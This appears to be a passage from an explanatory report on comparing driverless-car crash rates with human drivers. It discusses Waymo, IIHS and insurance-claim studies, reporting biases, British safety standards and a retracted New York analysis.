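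The commission also placed the protection of individuals above utilitarian considerations. Its rules would therefore be a poor basis for deploying cars that are worse than human drivers now in the hope that they will save lives later. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, call this ethically controversial because it puts today's road users at risk to benefit future ones. They report that the German car industry has made positive risk balance its main guide to acceptable safety. Their definition of positive risk balance is slightly weaker than the commission's, since a car exactly as safe as a human driver would pass.

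### Does a good record predict the next mile?

A crash rate describes miles that cars have already driven. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman argues that any change in the vehicle, the software or the area of operation can make that rate a worse predictor of future crashes. Human drivers' habits also change, but they don't all change overnight. Koopman and Widen point out that some forecasts assume crashes happen independently, whereas one defective update or large power cut could cause many severe crashes at once.

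The best reply is that a crash record also tests how the company decides its software is safe enough to release. Before releasing a new version, Waymo sets out its reasons for that decision in a "safety case", a structured argument supported by test results. Waymo says its crash figures do not settle whether a new version is safe enough. They show afterwards whether its way of deciding was sound, which gives some reason to trust the next decision. The company has changed its software repeatedly and expanded to new cities, and it reports fewer injury crashes than local drivers have in all five areas where it publishes a comparison.

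The strength of this evidence depends on the number of releases as well as the number of miles. Suppose a company has put out 20 major releases and none has caused a disaster. If each release had a 14% chance of causing one, the company would still have about a 5% chance of such a record (0.86²⁰), so the record can't rule out a slightly lower rate. Another billion miles on the twentieth release would show that this release was safe but reveal little about the next one. The August 2025 update that sent Waymo's cars past stopped school buses is evidence that its process can let a dangerous change through.

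Waymo acknowledges that the cities in its comparison with human drivers have no appreciable snowfall, so a regulator in a snowy city would have good reason to require a small fleet at first.

### Which drivers do the cars replace?

A lower crash rate saves lives only if driverless miles replace human ones. In April 2026, Waymo policy manager Anthony Perez said the company wanted to move people out of their personal cars and into Waymo's. Streetsblog (2026), a news site that covers transport from the standpoint of people who don't drive, objected that Waymo had offered no proof that it was doing so. If most Waymo passengers would otherwise have taken an Uber, Waymo's crash rate should be compared with that of Uber drivers. Some might have taken a train, and Koopman notes that mass transit is safer per passenger-mile than driving.

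Miles driven without a passenger also affect the comparison. In July, Streetsblog (2026) reported an estimate that Waymo's cars in California travel 0.71 miles empty for every mile with a passenger, compared with 0.49 for New York's Ubers and Lyfts. A Waymo therefore drives 1.71 miles to carry someone one mile, while an Uber drives 1.49. To cause no more crashes per passenger-mile, the Waymo needs a crash rate per mile 13% lower than the Uber's, and 42% lower than that of people driving themselves, who cover no empty miles. Waymo's reported advantage in injury crashes is much larger than both figures, and the company says its empty driving is decreasing.

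Each choice of reference driver answers a different question:

| Reference driver | What the comparison tests | Do the data exist? |
|---|---|---|
| All local drivers | Whether the cars do less harm than today's traffic | Yes, in police and mileage records |
| Sober driver watching the danger | Whether the car avoids crashes as well as an attentive person | Only in simulation |
| Driver of a new car | Whether the benefit comes from the automated driving or from modern equipment | Partly, in insurance claims |
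| Taxi or ride-hail driver | Whether passengers who switch to robotaxis are safer | Very patchy |
| "Careful and competent" driver | Whether the car meets a legal standard of driving | No agreed crash rate |

### Average drivers and attentive ones

Waymo compares its cars with all local drivers because it wants to measure how the cars change safety on today's roads. Researchers have assessed earlier technologies, such as automatic emergency braking, in the same way. The comparison makes sense for public health because drunk and tired drivers are part of current traffic, and a robotaxi that takes one of them home can prevent harm.

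The average death rate for human drivers is a low standard for judging how well a car drives, because it includes deaths caused by drunk drivers. Suppose, with invented figures, that drunk drivers cover 2% of all miles and cause 30% of all deaths. Sober drivers then cause 70% of deaths over 98% of miles, so their death rate is 29% below the average. A driverless car with a death rate 10% below the average would still kill about 26% more people per mile than sober drivers do.

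Waymo says a local benchmark for sober drivers is difficult to build because impaired drivers' crashes and miles are both hard to estimate. The missing mileage may matter less than it seems. If drunk drivers in the example covered 5% of miles, the sober rate would be 26% below average, which is close to 29%. Tiredness and distraction are harder to remove from the average, because most people drive tired or distracted some of the time and the police often can't tell afterwards.

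Waymo can compare its software in simulation with a computer model of a driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", or NIEON. The model estimates when such a person would react to a developing danger and what they would do. In 2022 the company reported results for reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which the software and the model each took the place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The software avoided 75% of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 62.5% and 84% for the model.

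NIEON is a demanding standard, since no real driver is always attentive. But the simulations started from crashes that human drivers had failed to avoid, so they couldn't reveal situations that people usually handle well and the software handles badly, such as a closed freeway lane. A good result therefore shows that the software responds quickly to conflicts, but not that it rarely causes them.

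### New cars and professional drivers

Waymo's cars are much newer than most of the cars around them. Koopman and Widen warn that this can produce what they call a risk subsidy. Suppose that average drivers in average cars have 100 crashes over some distance. The same drivers would have 80 if their cars had automatic emergency braking, while a driverless car with the same braking system has 90. The driverless car has 10% fewer crashes than the average only because of its braking system, and it has 12.5% more than human drivers would have in the same car.

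Something similar may have happened with driver assistance. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis estimating that early users of one automation feature had 11% more crashes with it on than with it off, although their cars still crashed much less than the American average.

A passenger choosing between a new Waymo and an old taxi has no reason to care whether the brakes or the software make the ride safer, but a government deciding whether to promote driverless cars or just require better brakes does. Waymo has worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re to compare insurance claims against its cars with claims against people driving the latest generation of vehicles. This comparison is the most direct check on how much of any safety advantage comes from Waymo's cars being newer, though the drivers of new cars may also differ from other drivers in age, income and caution.

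Taxi and ride-hail drivers would be the natural comparison for a robotaxi. Waymo agrees that this comparison could be informative, but says there are no public data on these drivers' crashes and mileage that cover a wide range of outcomes.

Koopman argues against using the minimum standard for a licence by imagining a city in which every car drives as well as the average licensed 18-year-old. Each car would meet the standard applied to people, but the roads could become much more dangerous. Human 18-year-olds are a small share of drivers, they improve within a few years, and more experienced drivers often compensate for their mistakes.

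### Britain's careful and competent driver

British law sets a standard higher than the average driver's. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare safety principles aimed at making authorised cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads safer than they would be without the cars.

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, sets out the government's draft principles. It reports that the Law Commissions, the public bodies that review the law, had considered three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and a car that is safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer.

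The draft sets the standard at a careful and competent driver. The department considers this higher than the average, which includes drunk or distracted drivers and skilled drivers who don't always take care. The department rejected a higher standard partly because nobody had defined one and because it expected stricter rules to delay the cars and their benefits. A proposed UN regulation, which should take effect in early 2027 if countries adopt it, uses almost the same standard.

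The ten draft principles mostly describe how the car should behave. It should obey traffic law, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and weather, deal safely with other road users and emergency services, and recognise the limits of its design. Under the tenth principle, comparisons with people should use comparable places and British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. A comparison with all drivers in Phoenix would not meet these conditions.

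The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British fleets will be too small to give statistically meaningful results in the short to medium term, and some police forces' collision records are unreliable. The government also has to decide whether to authorise a car before crash figures for it are available.

The department expects that if cars drive carefully and competently when assessed, the whole fleet will be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is the most doubtful step in its reasoning, because assessors can only test situations they have thought of. The British approach therefore partly brings back the list of hazards that a human benchmark was supposed to make unnecessary. The Act does provide a later check by requiring the transport secretary to publish a report each year on how the cars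 have performed.

Before drafting the principles, the government asked for evidence and received 80 responses, which the Department for Transport (2026) summarises in a separate document, also titled *Automated vehicles*. Some respondents thought that a human benchmark, especially the average driver, was unambitious and poorly defined, and pointed to the stricter standards for rail and aviation. Others said nobody had a practical method for comparing automated vehicles with human drivers at scale. Some proposed checking the quality of a company's engineering and testing before deployment, then comparing its cars with human drivers once there were enough data. That order seems the most workable, because it doesn't require a crash rate before there are crash data to calculate one.

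Participants in the department's public workshops found the phrase ambiguous, but accepted it more readily once they understood that it meant better than average. One suggestion was to use the advanced driving exam as a benchmark. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard for automated lane-keeping systems, based on a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. According to BIBA (2026), the trade body for British insurance brokers, the British consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, and the final principles should go to Parliament in 2027.

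### The New York dispute

In July 2026 Hunter College's Sam Schwartz Transportation Research Program and Open Plans, a New York group that campaigns to reduce driving, tried to compare Waymo with professional drivers. New York State still requires a human behind the wheel, but the researchers argued that robotaxis there would mainly replace taxi, Uber and Lyft drivers.

Open Plans' announcement *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* said that Waymo's cars had 67% fewer injury crashes per mile than the city's for-hire vehicles. But it put their rate of fatal or serious-injury crashes at 1.5 times the for-hire rate, and at more than three times that rate in the San Francisco Bay Area. It also said that New York's for-hire vehicles were 14 times safer than the city's average human driver.

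City Journal, a policy magazine whose article favoured allowing robotaxis in New York, gives the numbers behind these claims:

| | Waymo, nationwide since 2020 | New York for-hire vehicles, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | 220 million | 1.75 billion |
| Crashes with a death or serious injury | 3 | 16 |
| Rate per million miles | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.003 to 0.040 | 0.005 to 0.015 |
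| All injury crashes per million miles | 0.71 | 2.15 |

The ratio of 1.5 is calculated correctly, but it is based on three crashes. At the for-hire rate, a fleet driving 220 million miles would average two such crashes and would have three or more about a third of the time by chance. The report acknowledged that its data could not rule out a comparable rate for Waymo. The announcement also said that firm conclusions were difficult, but still called Waymo's severe outcomes "troublingly higher".

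Sam Schwartz, who founded the Hunter programme, compared Waymo to "a rookie hitter who goes two for five" and then claims to be a .400 hitter. He told Streetsblog that the company's roughly 200 million miles were only about a thousandth of one percent of what Americans had driven over the same six years. Waymo has replied in print to this kind of objection that its share of all driving is irrelevant, and that the comparison depends on the number of events in the smaller group and the size of the difference. Waymo is right. Its rate of 0.71 per million miles implies about 156 injury crashes in 220 million miles, which is plenty to distinguish it from a rate of 2.15. Schwartz's baseball comparison fits his own programme's finding much better, because that finding used only three events.

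In one of the three crashes, an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco on 19 January 2025 when a human driver in a Tesla ran into the line of stopped cars at 98 mph (Miller, 2026, *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*). The Tesla hit another car, killing one of the people in it, and pushed that car into the Waymo. Without this crash, Waymo's rate would be almost exactly the same as the for-hire rate. But it would be unfair to remove it without also removing any of the 16 for-hire crashes in which the taxi or Uber driver was equally blameless. A result that disappears when one crash is removed is too weak to support a claim about who drives better.

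The report's inconsistent definitions of injury were a more serious problem, because data from more miles would not have fixed them. For all New York traffic, the report counted 3,188 crashes with a death or serious injury, using police records and a broad definition that included concussions and fractures. For the for-hire fleet, it used records from the city's taxi regulator, which count only "critical" injuries, those that threaten life or are likely to cause long-term disability. City Journal credits Jonathan Nolan with pointing out the mismatch.

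The mismatch shows in the ratio of serious crashes to fatal ones. Citywide, there were about 13 crashes with a death or serious injury for every fatal crash. The for-hire fleet had 16 such crashes, 15 of them fatal, which would mean that its drivers almost never seriously injured someone without killing them. The claim that for-hire vehicles were 14 times safer seems to come from the same mismatch. By the report's figures, Uber and Lyft drivers had slightly more injury crashes per mile than New York drivers in general, and yellow taxis had even more.

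City Journal assumed that for-hire vehicles had the same ratio of serious to fatal crashes as the rest of the city. That gives for-hire vehicles about 190 serious or fatal crashes instead of 16, and makes Waymo's rate about one-eighth of theirs. Nobody has shown that the assumption is true, and taxis may well have a different mix of crashes. But a much smaller correction would erase the 1.5-fold difference. If a consistent definition added just eight crashes to the for-hire total of 16, the two rates would be equal.

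The comparison also mixed cities. Waymo cautioned against extrapolating its safety record from one place to another, according to *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026). New York has lower speed limits than many of the places where Waymo operates, and no fleet has driven there without a human behind the wheel. For the same reason, the finding that favours Waymo, a 67% reduction in injury crashes, is not a forecast for New York either.

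The researchers later retracted the safety analysis. According to an editor's note on Nessen's article, they cited "data discrepancies" in city figures on serious and fatal for-hire crashes and problems in how city agencies define such crashes. By December 2026, the web page for the report, Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, called Waymo's preliminary record "encouraging" and no longer listed the 1.5 figure among its main findings.

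The page still says that for-hire drivers are safer than everyday drivers, a claim that now needs better evidence. It also calls for New York to make companies compare their cars with for-hire drivers before they can get a licence. That requirement would be reasonable for a taxi service, but no company can meet it properly until the city records serious injuries the same way for taxis as for everyone else. City Journal, which rejected the report's comparison of serious and fatal crashes, also calls for the city to publish crash data with consistent definitions.

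## How are crash rates compared, and what do they show about injuries?

Researchers calculate a crash rate by dividing the number of crashes by the number of miles driven. The New York researchers made an error because their two sources counted serious injuries differently. Several other choices can make the same fleet look safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

### Crashes or crashed vehicles

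Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. The police record one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles. Now suppose a driverless car covers 100 miles and collides with a car outside its fleet, so its owner reports one crash in 100 miles. The driverless car crashed once in 100 miles, just as each of the two people did, but its reported crash rate is twice as high.

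Waymo uses an example like this to explain why it publishes a vehicle-level rate, the number of vehicles involved in crashes divided by miles driven. By that measure, all three drivers have a rate of one per 100 miles. Official summaries often list crashes instead of vehicles, so it is easy to use the wrong human rate for comparison. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless fleet with 2.5 crashes per million miles would look 32% worse than human drivers if compared with their crash rate, but 24% better if correctly compared with their vehicle-level rate.

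Counting injured people creates a different problem: as a fleet grows, its injuries per mile fall even if each car crashes as often as before. This happens because a larger share of its crashes are between two of its own cars, and if one passenger is hurt in such a crash, there is only one injury for two crashed cars.

### Crashes the police never hear about

A federal order requires companies to report driverless crashes to NHTSA, and until June 2025 it covered even trivial damage. Human drivers often don't report their crashes to anyone. Waymo cites a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. For crashes that only damage property, Waymo gives the unreported share as 60% in one place and nearly 70% in another.

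If human drivers and driverless cars each have 100 injury crashes over the same distance, the police will record about 68 of the human drivers' crashes, while the driverless car company will report all 100 of its own. The driverless cars' injury crash rate will then look about 47% higher, although the two rates are equal. To correct for this, researchers can divide the police count by 0.68.

This correction raises the average for human drivers in Waymo's cities from about 2.56 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so Waymo has 82% fewer such crashes than they do, rather than 74% fewer. The true effect could be larger or smaller, because 32% is a national estimate and under-reporting seems to vary by place.

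Minor contacts distort the comparison much more. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared reported crashes in San Francisco without matching the definitions of a crash. It reported 14.1 crashes per million miles for Waymo's driverless cars and 15.5 for Uber's human drivers, which would suggest that Waymo had almost no advantage.

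Researchers can avoid some of this by counting only crashes after which a vehicle was towed, but companies often tow a car with a damaged sensor that a person would have driven home. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 reported crashes in which only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes made up about ten times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones, but no reversing crashes remained when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

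Airbags are a better marker, since they go off in hard impacts and companies and police both record them.

### Roads, neighbourhoods and hours

Suppose people have four crashes per million miles on city streets and one on freeways, and drive half their miles on each, so their average is 2.5. A driverless fleet that drives only on city streets and has three crashes per million miles has a crash rate 25% lower than people's on those streets, even though it is 20% higher than their overall average.

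Waymo therefore compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets only. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind IIHS's findings, does the same. Neither comparison covers freeways, so neither measures how dangerous Waymo's failures at freeway closures were.

Crash rates also vary within a city. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes a driverless fleet in San Francisco that began in areas where people crash less than the county average. After the commercial launch, the cars spent more time in dense districts, and the human crash rate for the places they drove rose to over 30% above the county's. If the county rate is 4 and the human rate on those streets is 5.2, a fleet with a rate of 4.5 crashes about 13% more often than the county's drivers but about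 13% less often than people driving on the same streets.

To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by how much its cars drive there. The adjustment is sensible, and outsiders can check it because Waymo publishes the crash and mileage figures for small squares of the map.

Nobody can make a similar adjustment for time of day, because the mileage figures for human drivers are annual averages. About 41% of the Waymo crashes in Teoh and colleagues' study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars drive more at night, when crash rates are higher, the human benchmark is too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than it looks. But the higher share could also mean that the cars perform worse in the dark, and the share alone can't show which explanation is right.

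### Empty cars and pooled software

A driverless car may have no one inside when it crashes. Suppose everyone in a crash has a 20% chance of being hurt. When two cars with only their drivers aboard collide, the chance that at least one person is hurt is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. If one of the cars is empty, the chance is 20%. A fleet of empty cars that had the same collisions as human drivers would therefore have 44% fewer injury crashes.

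Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed, 31 involved an empty car. Six of those 31 caused more than property damage, compared with 15 of the 33 with passengers. If the empty cars' crashes had been as harmful as the others, Waymo's 81% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to about 74%. Jang compared the share of crashes that injured someone, which was 28% for driverless cars of all companies and 66% for human drivers. The share was 44% for driverless cars with someone aboard, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between driverless cars and human drivers.

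Empty cars prevent some injuries because nobody inside can be hurt, but this benefit is unrelated to how well the software drives, and the extra traffic from empty cars could cancel it out. Waymo says that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars explain only a small part of the reduction in injury crashes.

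Waymo also pools the miles driven by every version of its software, which could hide a recent decline in safety. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles with 0.5 injury crashes per million, then installs a bad update and drives 5 million miles with 2 per million. Its overall rate is 60 crashes in 105 million miles, or 0.57 per million. If human drivers have a rate of 1.5, the fleet's overall rate is 62% lower than theirs, even though its rate since the update is 33% higher.

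Waymo argues in its defence that splitting the miles into smaller groups makes the results less certain. This argument was stronger when the fleet was small. The company now drives about 50 million miles a quarter and can expect around 34 injury crashes in that time, enough to notice if the rate doubled.

Waymo's published figures suggest that its crash rate has fallen. By 71.1 million miles, its cars had been in 34 crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, or 0.48 per million miles. By June 2026 the total was about 80 in 271.3 million miles, so the rate over the later 200 million miles was about 0.23 per million. Changes in Waymo's counting rules or mix of cities may explain some of the fall, but safety doesn't seem to have worsened overall. The cars could still have been more dangerous for a few weeks after an update that the company then withdrew, without this being visible in the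 pooled figures.

### The RAVE checklist

In January 2024 specialists from universities, insurers and driverless-car companies met in Washington to agree on how to do such comparisons. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024), in *RAVE Checklist*, published the result, fifteen recommendations for "retrospective automated vehicle evaluation". They fall into three groups:

- On data, researchers should match the definitions of crashes and miles, prefer outcomes they can measure directly, be careful when they adjust the data, and state the uncertainty. Where they can't remove a bias, they should test how much it matters or choose the assumption that makes driverless cars look worse.
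- On openness, they should name their sources, describe both groups of vehicles and the driverless service, document each step, and admit the study's limits.
- On interpretation, they should build on earlier work, ask a specific question and draw no wider conclusion than the study allows. They should be wary of assuming that a fleet with fewer minor crashes will also have fewer severe ones, and they should give crashes per mile and not miles per crash.

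Comparing miles per crash can mislead. If one fleet averages 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another averages 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000, both beat their benchmarks by 250,000 miles. But the first fleet's crash rate is 25% below its benchmark, while the second's is 50% below.

Staff from Waymo and Cruise helped write the checklist, as did Teoh and Kidd of IIHS. The companies' involvement is a reason for some caution, although the rule about unfavourable assumptions works against their interests. Waymo says it designed its research to follow the checklist, and that the checklist is becoming an international standard.

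### Waymo's figures to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car, more than a third of them in the previous six months. The company calls these miles "rider-only", even when the car has no passenger. Its crash-rate comparison counts every crash in which a Waymo, moving or stopped in traffic, made contact with another road user or object, regardless of fault.

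The counts below come from Waymo's percentages. The confidence intervals are calculated as if Waymo's crashes were independent and the human benchmark were exact, so they don't include any error in the benchmark.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% fewer |
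| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer | 77% to 85% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% fewer |

The result for serious injuries is based on three crashes, and Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report. A few late reports would not change the result much, since even nine such crashes would be 84% fewer than expected. The airbag result is probably the most reliable of the three results because it includes 80 crashes, needs no correction for under-reporting, and doesn't depend on whether anybody was in the Waymo.

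The reductions vary a good deal between cities:

| | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference in injury crashes | Difference in airbag crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer | 77% fewer |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer | 84% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer | 77% fewer |
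| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% fewer | 92% fewer |

Most of this variation comes from the human benchmark. Waymo's injury rate is between 0.52 and 0.86 everywhere, while the human benchmark in San Francisco is more than three times the benchmark in Phoenix. Human drivers in San Francisco have only about 1.5 times as many airbag crashes per mile as those in Phoenix, so the cities may differ more in how often police record minor injuries, or how often cars hit pedestrians and cyclists, than in how often cars crash hard. The 90% and 71% figures therefore don't show that Waymo's software drives better in San Francisco.

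### The Insurance Institute's study

Teoh and colleagues dealt with under-reporting by removing driverless crashes that people would not have reported, rather than adding the crashes that people had failed to report.

The analysis began with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates and updates left 977 separate incidents. Of these, 239 were excluded because they did not happen on a public road, were not crashes, or happened while a person was driving. Another two were excluded because their descriptions were unusable, which left 736.

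The three researchers then read each description and, ignoring the car's costly sensors and company name, judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79. To be cautious, they counted both groups, which made up 22% of the total. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver, over about 50 million miles.

Their data show how much depends on what counts as a crash. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles:

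| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every crash reported to NHTSA | 372 | 7.4 | 83% more |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% fewer |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% fewer |

The judgements were subjective, but they fit other evidence about the crashes. NHTSA's files mention police involvement in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the "no" cases. If the researchers had been too quick to dismiss crashes, the 16% figure would probably be higher.

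The 68% reduction has a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, with an interval from 68% to 89%, based on 14 Waymo crashes. The reports on another seven Waymo crashes didn't establish how badly anyone was hurt. Counting all seven as injury crashes, without a similar change to the human figure, still gives a 72% reduction.

Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. The San Francisco figure is based on 25 crashes, and the true reduction could be anywhere from about 4% to 58%. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, but it had driven just 555,000 miles there and been in two crashes, while human drivers would average 1.9 over that distance. Two crashes are compatible with anything from 87% below the human rate to almost four times that rate,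 so the Austin result is very little evidence of whether Waymo crashes more or less often than human drivers there.

The overall figure doesn't adjust for the mix of cities, though doing so changes it little. Waymo drove about a third of its miles in San Francisco, where the human crash rate was lowest, while people did most of their driving around Phoenix and Los Angeles. If we weight each city's human rate by Waymo's miles there, the reduction is 67%.

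### Why the two sets of figures differ

Waymo's 82% and IIHS's 68% aren't directly comparable, because Waymo's figure is for crashes that injured someone, while most of the crashes in IIHS's figure injured nobody. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found 81%.

That agreement is partly luck, though, because the two teams counted differently. In San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS estimates 1.27. Correcting IIHS's figure for under-reporting would raise it only to about 1.87. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, since IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo concentrates on the dense districts where its cars drive. California's crash records also often lack exact locations, so IIHS had to match many crashes to the area by place name.

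The teams also counted Waymo's crashes differently. Waymo included any crash in which someone alleged an injury, even a minor one, and found 0.67 per million miles in San Francisco. IIHS excluded crashes it thought people would not have reported, and found 0.31. Waymo's method gives higher rates for both human drivers and driverless cars, so the two teams' ratios between those rates differ less than the rates themselves.

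We can test how much the result depends on these choices by combining the figures least favourable to Waymo. We compare Waymo's own higher injury rates up to June 2026 with IIHS's human rates, without correcting for under-reporting or for where in the city the cars drive. Waymo still has 58% fewer injury crashes in Phoenix, 47% fewer in San Francisco, 50% fewer in Los Angeles and 63% fewer in Austin. The comparison is unfair to Waymo, and the years don't match. But it suggests that there is a reduction whichever method is used, and that the choice of method affects whether it is nearer 50% or 80%.

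### Insurance claims and newer cars

Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Waymo's study with Swiss Re counted claims that other people made against its cars and against human drivers from the same areas. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports nine claims for property damage and two for injuries in 25.3 million driverless miles.

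Waymo's advantage was almost as large over people driving newer cars, from the model years 2018 to 2021:

| | Fewer claims than all drivers | Fewer claims than drivers of newer cars |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 88% | 86% |
| Injury | 92% | 90% |

These percentages imply that average drivers would have had about 25 injury claims over the same distance, and drivers of newer cars about 20. Newer cars therefore seem to have fewer claims, but this accounts for only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

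Liability claims also come closer to measuring who caused the crash, since a driver who runs into the back of a stationary Waymo has little basis for a claim. That may be why they show larger reductions than Waymo's crash figures do. But with only two injury claims, the long-run average could be as high as about seven, so the reduction compared with newer cars could be as low as 64%. Injury claims can also arrive long after a crash.

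Jang warns insurers against applying this record to a new city or new software without adjustment. Jang's pricing model gives a city's own Waymo crashes a weight of 0.12 to 0.46 and draws the rest of the estimate from other places. Even Waymo's established cities don't yet have enough crashes for an insurer to rely mainly on local data.

### The crashes that remain

Waymo's advantage is smallest in rear-end crashes. By June 2026, its cars had been in 88 rear-end crashes with an injury, 48% fewer than the roughly 169 expected at the human rate (interval roughly 36% to 58%). These crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers.

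The difference is much larger in other types of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. It had 7 with pedestrians instead of 93, and 9 with cyclists instead of 65. IIHS had found no advantage with cyclists, but it had only three crashes to analyze.

The obvious explanation is that software can stop a car from hitting the vehicle in front but has little control over the driver behind. IIHS's figures for two-vehicle crashes fit this explanation. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human-driven cars did and were rear-ended 40% less often, although the second difference could be due to chance.

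Jang found the same pattern across all companies. Human drivers strike and are struck equally often in rear-end crashes with each other, since each crash involves one of each. For every 100 serious rear-end crashes in which an automated car was struck, there were about 12 in which one struck another vehicle. Without Waymo the figure was 14, but it might be as high as 45 because there were so few crashes.

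Waymo's cars evidently don't get hit from behind more often than human drivers do. A car that brakes whenever there is a 2% chance that an object is solid will sometimes brake needlessly, which can cause rear-end crashes. If Waymo's cars do cause some crashes this way, they avoid enough other rear-end crashes to offset them.

Jang's study covers every company because it compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. The share of crashes in which a car turned across oncoming traffic was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was also much smaller. These shares don't show how often driverless cars crash over a given distance. Suppose people have 100 crashes over some distance, 20 of them while turning. A driverless fleet with 50 crashes over the same distance, 5 of them while turning, has a turning share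 of 10%, half the human share. A fleet with 400 crashes, 40 of them while turning, also has a 10% share, but it has twice as many turning crashes as people do.

Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify the companies' crash descriptions, and checked the results against the coded fields in the same reports. The coded fields showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model's classification matched in only seven of them. The model's results apparently reflected how the companies had framed the crashes, so Jang relied on the coded fields for the rear-end result.

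### Companies that don't publish their miles

NHTSA's order requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on measurement in deployed AI systems, treats such reports as useful for monitoring safety problems, but says stronger comparative claims require studies that also measure how much the cars drove. In December 2025, Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, wrote that only Waymo had published enough data for a rigorous analysis. IIHS agreed in July 2026 that the other companies' crash rates could not be calculated from the data they had released.

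IIHS's data include 141 crashes reported by Cruise and 53 by Zoox. About 35% of Cruise's crashes were serious enough to report to the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. The difference could mean that Cruise had serious crashes more often per mile, or that it had them as often as Waymo but had fewer minor ones.

Driverless crashes are hard to pick out of the reports because companies label them differently. When nobody is driving, Waymo records the type of operator as "none", while Cruise recorded a remote operator. According to Jang, keeping only the reports marked "none" from 2021 to 2024 leaves 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined.

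*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates the missing miles from industry totals and company milestones. By its estimate, reported incidents fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. Part of that fall may not reflect better safety, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor incidents in June 2025. An industry-wide rate also can't show whether a small company is much worse than Waymo, because Waymo drives so many of the miles.

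Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report their monthly mileage for each location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. This would be a small burden for the companies, because their cars already record every mile.

### Tesla's claims

For years, Tesla has published the average distance its cars travel between crashes while using its driver-assistance software, alongside a much shorter distance for American drivers in general. The software is Level 2, so a human driver must supervise it.

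The earlier example of streets and freeways shows why such a comparison can mislead. People in that example have one crash per million miles on freeways and 2.5 on all roads together. If they used an assistance system only on freeways, and it made no difference, they would still go 2.5 times as far between crashes with it as the average driver does. If the maker also counted only crashes that set off an airbag, say half of them, while the national figure included every crash reported to the police, the system would seem to make cars go five times as far.

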